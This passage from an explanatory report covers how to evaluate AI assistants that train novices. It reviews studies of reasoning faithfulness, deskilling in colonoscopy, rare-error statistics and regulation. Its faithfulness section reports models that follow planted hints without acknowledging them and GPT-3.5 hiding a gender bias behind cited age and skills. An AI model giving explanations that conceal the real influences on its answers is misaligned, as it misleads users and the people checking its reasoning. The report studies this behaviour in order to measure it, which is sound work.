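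A perfect score would be 1. An AI that listed every reading every time would never omit a cause, but it couldn't teach a novice which readings mattered.

Another method is to plant a misleading hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. The model answered a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answered again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favoured it.
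3. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as influential.
4. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. They did so least often, 35.5% of the time on average, when the hint was that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. These figures depend partly on the method of judging. The overall rate was 69.7% with one method and 82.6% with another.

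Users often see only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answers for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained them. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, but these are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. In a repair shop, a note in the log that someone replaced the cable last time could act as a hint. The assistant might recommend a new cable because of the note but cite only the symptoms in its answer.

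*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In its tests, the chance that at least one of 16 responses to the same question acknowledged a professor's hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the others. This is a fair point about what the models can report, but a novice normally reads only one explanation, and an omission can mislead them whatever its cause.

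Hints are also artificial, so other researchers have changed ordinary facts in the questions instead. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else unchanged, it still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender. On medical questions, GPT-3.5 and two other models, all now old, made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced them.

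The results for newer models are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, such as a patient of a different age. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

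If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The observers were also language models, so it is unclear how much the same explanations would help a human novice.

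Looking inside a model has not yet provided an easier way to test whether it can be trusted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped an AI agent predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but their output almost never included the causal link between them.

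Editing the prompt and running the model again worked much better. In one case, a model misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, which showed that the names had caused the error. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars. Developers of a maintenance assistant could therefore afford to alter the readings in thousands of past cases and publish how often its explanations omitted a real influence or cited a false one.

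### Errors too rare to see

Suppose novices handle 300 simulated alarms with an AI and none of them makes a dangerous mistake. If the true rate of such mistakes were 1%, the chance of this result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even a perfect record can't quite rule out a dangerous mistake rate of about 1% by the usual 95% standard. At a plant with 20 such alarms a day, that rate would mean a dangerous mistake every five days on average.

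In general, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Nashville's trainees completed 1,120 sessions in six months, and at that pace they would need more than 13 years to reach 30,000. Comparing two systems would take even more trials, about 235,000 of each to detect that one halves the failure rate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

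The best remedy is to practise the dangerous situations deliberately. For example, a trainer can run 300 simulations of a fault that occurs in one job in 1,000. If nobody mishandles it, the rate of mishandling is probably below 1%, which would mean fewer than one dangerous mistake of this kind in 100,000 jobs (0.001 × 0.01).

A list of faults covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and operators who expect trouble may be more alert than they would be on a quiet night shift. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, recommend that simulations also include failures of the technology, such as corrupted data, incorrect prompts and findings that contradict the AI. A plant could add these to its list and mix them into ordinary simulator shifts so that operators don't know when to expect them.

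### Learners who are programs

A person's skill has to be inferred from what they do. Developers sometimes test a tutor on simulated learners, as PACE's developers did, because they can set a simulated learner's true skill and check whether the tutor estimates it correctly. Such tests can reveal programming errors and show how quickly the tutor detects that a learner has forgotten a step. They are also easy enough to repeat thousands of times.

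Tests with simulated learners can't show that people learn in the way the program assumes. If the tutor and the simulated learner both use the same formula for forgetting, the tutor will appear to work even if the formula is wrong. A simulated learner also doesn't get bored, misread a diagram or follow advice to avoid an argument unless someone programs it to.

Developers can check the tutor's mastery estimates against trainees' results on an independent exam. Before the exam, the tutor would predict each trainee's result on each skill. Trainees should then correctly perform about 80% of the skills that it put at 80% mastery. People, or at least a different system, should grade the exam so that the tutor doesn't grade its own trainees. Velicki and colleagues add that an automated surgical score must remain valid across hospitals and not depend on factors such as camera angle.

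### Skill after months with an AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Once the tool was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop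 of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come.

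In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. This difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the second-period rates both with and without the AI. So could deskilling, if doctors had stopped searching carefully and the AI only partly made up for it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter of the same title, argue that doctors may have shifted attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the same exchange of letters, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating"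 and asked for rigorous trials.

Two other studies found no decline in detection without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo et al., 2025) followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors may have improved over that time anyway, which could have hidden a decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) included less experienced doctors. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations before they had an AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

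| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but over many months of examining real patients they showed no clear sign of having learned from it. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but their patients in the last phase were older and more likely to have growths. After adjustment, the odds of finding a growth were almost the same as before (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss.

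Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be a temporary habit that fades once people work alone again. That would reassure a hospital that plans to remove its AI more than one whose AI fails unexpectedly. Neither study included a group of doctors who never had the AI, which would have shown how much rates changed for other reasons.

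### Updates after the test

A trial tests one version of an AI, and developers may replace it before the results appear. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints, while an earlier study had found 39%. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient, but the company serving the model may also have updated it between the studies. There is no way to tell how much each contributed to the difference.

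An update can make a system more accurate but also more dangerous for people who are used to the old version. If experienced users have learned that the AI tends to confuse leaks with faulty sensors, they will check those diagnoses. If a new version gets leaks right but sometimes misses stuck valves, they could miss the new errors. Even without an update, performance can drift as equipment, patients or procedures change, and Velicki and colleagues advise hospitals to expect this.

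Developers can keep a fixed set of test cases, including dangerous faults and altered readings, and run every new version on it before release. This takes hours rather than months. If the new version makes different mistakes or gives different reasons, a sample of users should repeat the test with wrong advice. The system's owner also needs to be able to refuse or reverse an update.

### What law and standards demand

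According to the EXPLAIN Project guidebook, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, including the measures against automation bias described earlier.

Neither duty applies yet. Most of the Act's provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both duties to the dates given earlier, in December 2027 and August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards first. The political deal behind the amendment also promised no overlapping rules on machinery safety, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, so developers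 of AI for factory machines will need to check which rules apply to them.

NIST's four principles are non-binding guidance that AI systems should give meaningful, accurate explanations and recognise the limits of their knowledge.

None of these texts explicitly requires evidence that users learn anything. Article 14 comes closest to requiring evidence that they resist wrong advice, but it sets no test and no acceptable rate of over-reliance. A provider might try to comply with a warning and an override button, although Vicente and Matute's participants still made more errors with an AI they had been warned about than people who worked alone. NIST's call for meaningful explanations implies that someone should check whether users understand them, but checking this is easier than showing that the explanations improve users' decisions. The technical standards could specify how many wrong outputs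 a test must include and how to report people's responses.

### A trial that would meet these difficulties

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI that explains its diagnoses makes new plant technicians competent. It could randomly assign them to three groups that practise on the same simulated faults for the same 20 hours and learn the true cause after each one. The first group has no AI, the second sees the AI's diagnosis and the third sees the diagnosis with an explanation. The trial would run as follows:

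1. Before anyone uses the AI, the researchers fix its version, test its explanations by altering readings, and find out which faults it tends to get wrong.
2. Every technician diagnoses a set of faults alone, then joins a group and practises.
3. Everyone handles 60 short cases, with the AI if their group has one. It is wrong on 12 of these, which the researchers draw from a large pool of its real mistakes. On another six, the diagnosis is right but the explanation points to the wrong part. The researchers count how often people accept right and wrong diagnoses.
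4. Everyone then works alone on new faults, including the kinds that the AI gets wrong and some rare, dangerous ones. Examiners who don't know the groups do the scoring.
5. For the next six months, a randomly chosen half of the technicians in the two AI groups use the AI at work and the rest don't. Everyone then takes another test alone.
6. Supervisors record unsafe steps on real jobs, such as opening a vessel without confirming what it holds. These happen more often than injuries, so differences are easier to detect.

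Comparing the second and third groups would show what the explanation adds, and comparing either with the first would show whether the AI teaches more than practice alone. The fifth step would separate what people forget from what they lose by relying on the AI. If the company updates the AI during those months, the researchers would repeat the first step and retest some of the technicians.

Scores in Sherlock's first trial had a standard deviation of about 20 points in the control group. With the same spread, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with 80% power would take:

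2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63 people per group

The trial would need about 240 technicians, allowing for one in five to drop out. That is more than seven times as many as in Sherlock's first trial but fewer than half as many as in the lung scan experiments, so a large company or several small ones could manage it. The trial would still be far too small to compare injury rates, and the plants would have to keep recording unsafe steps and accidents for as long as they used the system.
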